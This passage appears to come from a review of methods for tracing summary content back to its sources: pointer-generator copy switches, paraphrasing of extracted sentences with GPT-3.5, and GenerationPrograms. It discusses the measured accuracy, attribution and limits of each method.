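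$P_{copy}(w)$ is the total attention on the places where $w$ appears in the source. Suppose $p_{gen}$ is 0.2, and "flood" has a probability of 0.1 in the vocabulary distribution and 0.6 in the copy distribution. Its final probability is 0.02 + 0.48 = 0.50, and copying accounts for 96% of that. "Blaze" does not appear in the article, so it could come only from the vocabulary distribution. If its probability there were 0.7, its final probability would be 0.14.

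Wilber and colleagues examined what the switch does in trained models. The average $p_{gen}$ was 0.204 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.828 on XSum, so there is less copying to trace on XSum, where summaries reword the source more. On CNN/DailyMail, the model was most inclined to copy currency symbols, interjections and names, which is useful because a wrong name or sum of money can do real harm. It used generation mostly to end sentences, with full stops and similar marks making up 92.1% of the tokens with a $p_{gen}$ above 0.95.

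A word generated with a high $p_{gen}$ may still reproduce the source, because the model often generated the word that came next in the passage it was copying. In the model's summaries, 52% of the five-token sequences that ended a sentence also appeared in the article, compared with 12% in the human summaries.

Wilber and colleagues also raised the minimum value of $p_{gen}$ to make the CNN/DailyMail model generate more. For an article about the footballer Raheem Sterling, who had scored six goals that season, a minimum of 0.75 produced a summary that gave his total as both six and three. With copying switched off, the summary opened with an invented match between the two Manchester clubs. These examples show what the generator does with little or no copying, but the researchers print only a few, and the model had learned to rely on copying, so they don't show how often a model trained to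 generate would make such errors.

Copying mainly hurts the wording, since the CNN/DailyMail model did little more than shorten sentences. The copy mechanism did raise ROUGE-1, by about nine points on CNN/DailyMail but only one on XSum.

Unlike an explanation added afterwards, the switch is part of the model's computation, but it covers only the final step. The attention weights and $p_{gen}$ both depend on vectors that already mix the source with the prefix. Their recorded values can show that "books" came from the second sentence of the library article, but not why the model put it after "Firefighters have ruined about 300".

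### Paraphrasing selected sentences

Another approach limits the text given to the model that writes the summary. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from 2023 in which a program called occams copied important sentences word for word from the documents. GPT-3.5 then rewrote them as a readable paragraph, with instructions not to add anything. For comparison, GPT-3.5 also summarized the full documents.

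An automatic search linked each summary sentence to three source sentences, and annotators noted whether any of the three contradicted it. The table gives the share of judgements in which annotators reported a contradiction.

| Documents | Paraphrased extract | Direct summary |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 5.6% | 13.3% |
| Cyber security reports, general analysts | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| Cyber security reports, experts | 8.9% | 10.0% |
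| Disaster reports and social media | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Each percentage is based on 90 judgements, three for each of 30 sentences, so the first row compares 5 contradictions with 12. The annotators also disagreed. For the cyber security reports, one analyst marked 16 contradictions, another three and the third none. Most of those cases involved a linked sentence about a related topic rather than an error in the summary. The comparison also favoured the paraphrases, at least for the news articles, because the search for their links covered only the short extract. That helps someone checking a summary, but it doesn't show that the summary is more accurate.

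The loss in coverage was small. The paraphrased extracts scored about one point lower on ROUGE-2 on two of the three datasets and half a point higher on the third, and most differences were not statistically significant.

Some errors survived the restriction. One paraphrase changed "likely" to "highly likely" when describing the chance that a network had been compromised. In another, a widow had known an alleged gunman for almost ten years, whereas in the source she had been married to him for that long. The extract is an exact copy, so we can place both errors in the rewriting step. We still don't know why GPT-3.5 added "highly", but we have much less text to search for the cause.

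An accurate record of the selected sentences also doesn't explain why they were selected. *AgenticSum* selects sentences before drafting too, and its published formula adds up all the attention weights within a sentence, then divides by the number of heads times the number of tokens. Each token's weights in each head sum to one, so every sentence scores exactly 1. If the software ranks sentences, it must calculate their scores differently.

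### Writing through editing steps

Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, make the record more detailed. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, reads the documents and writes a short program instead of a summary. Each line builds one sentence by paraphrasing, compressing or fusing numbered source sentences, usually with an instruction. For the library article, a line might be:

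`fusion(S3, S4, instruction="Say what firefighters did and where")`

A separate call to the model carries out the step and receives only those two sentences and the instruction. It might return "Firefighters spent six hours pumping out a library in Kent", and the program would automatically cite sentences 3 and 4. Steps can also take the results of other steps as input.

Wan and colleagues compared this with asking the same model to write and cite at once. Attribution F1 combines how fully the cited sentences support each statement with how accurate the individual citations are.

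| | Writing and citing at once | GenerationPrograms |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution F1, factual questions | 54.2 | 79.4 |
| Attribution F1, long answers | 54.0 | 82.8 |
| Attribution F1, summaries of several documents | 55.2 | 90.0 |
| ROUGE-L, long answers | 39.9 | 32.3 |
| ROUGE-L, summaries of several documents | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| Seconds per long answer | 3.7 | 12.7 |

The gain in attribution is large, although the scores are automatic, and those for the long answers matched human judgments on only 78.1% of 50 examples. The clearest drawback is the added time. The lower ROUGE-L for long answers may mostly reflect style, since the programs tend to produce longer text. A language model rated the two sets of answers almost equally correct (86.7 and 87.5), and two people who compared 25 of them with the reference answers rated the programs' versions higher (4.3 versus 3.8 out of 5).

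A citation is only useful if the cited inputs support the step's result. In an automatic check, they did so in 95.5% of steps for long answers and 85.8% for factual questions. Failed steps are easy to locate and quick to repair. Trying up to five new versions of each one raised the figures to 97.2% and 87.7%, and added only 1.8 seconds per long answer.

The program records exactly which source sentences each step could use, but not everything that shaped the result. The model that plans the steps has read all the documents, and its instructions can carry information from them, or from its training, into a step that cites neither. For example, the instruction "Say how firefighters tackled the blaze" would introduce the false word "blaze", and a reader could find it in the program. If the fusion step added "blaze" by itself, the only sign in the program would be a mismatch between the step's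 input and output. In both cases, the program would not show the model's association between firefighters and fires.

Wan and colleagues also apply the method to finished texts by asking the model for a program that would recreate them. The programs' citations matched human annotations with an F1 of 47.4, compared with 7.8 for asking a model directly for citations. Wan and colleagues call this contributive attribution, applying the term to the source documents rather than the training data. But the texts in this test were reference answers that the programs had not produced, and the recreated versions only partly overlapped with them (ROUGE-L of 50.7). A program that could have produced a sentence gives a plausible account of its sources, but the sentence may have been produced in another way.
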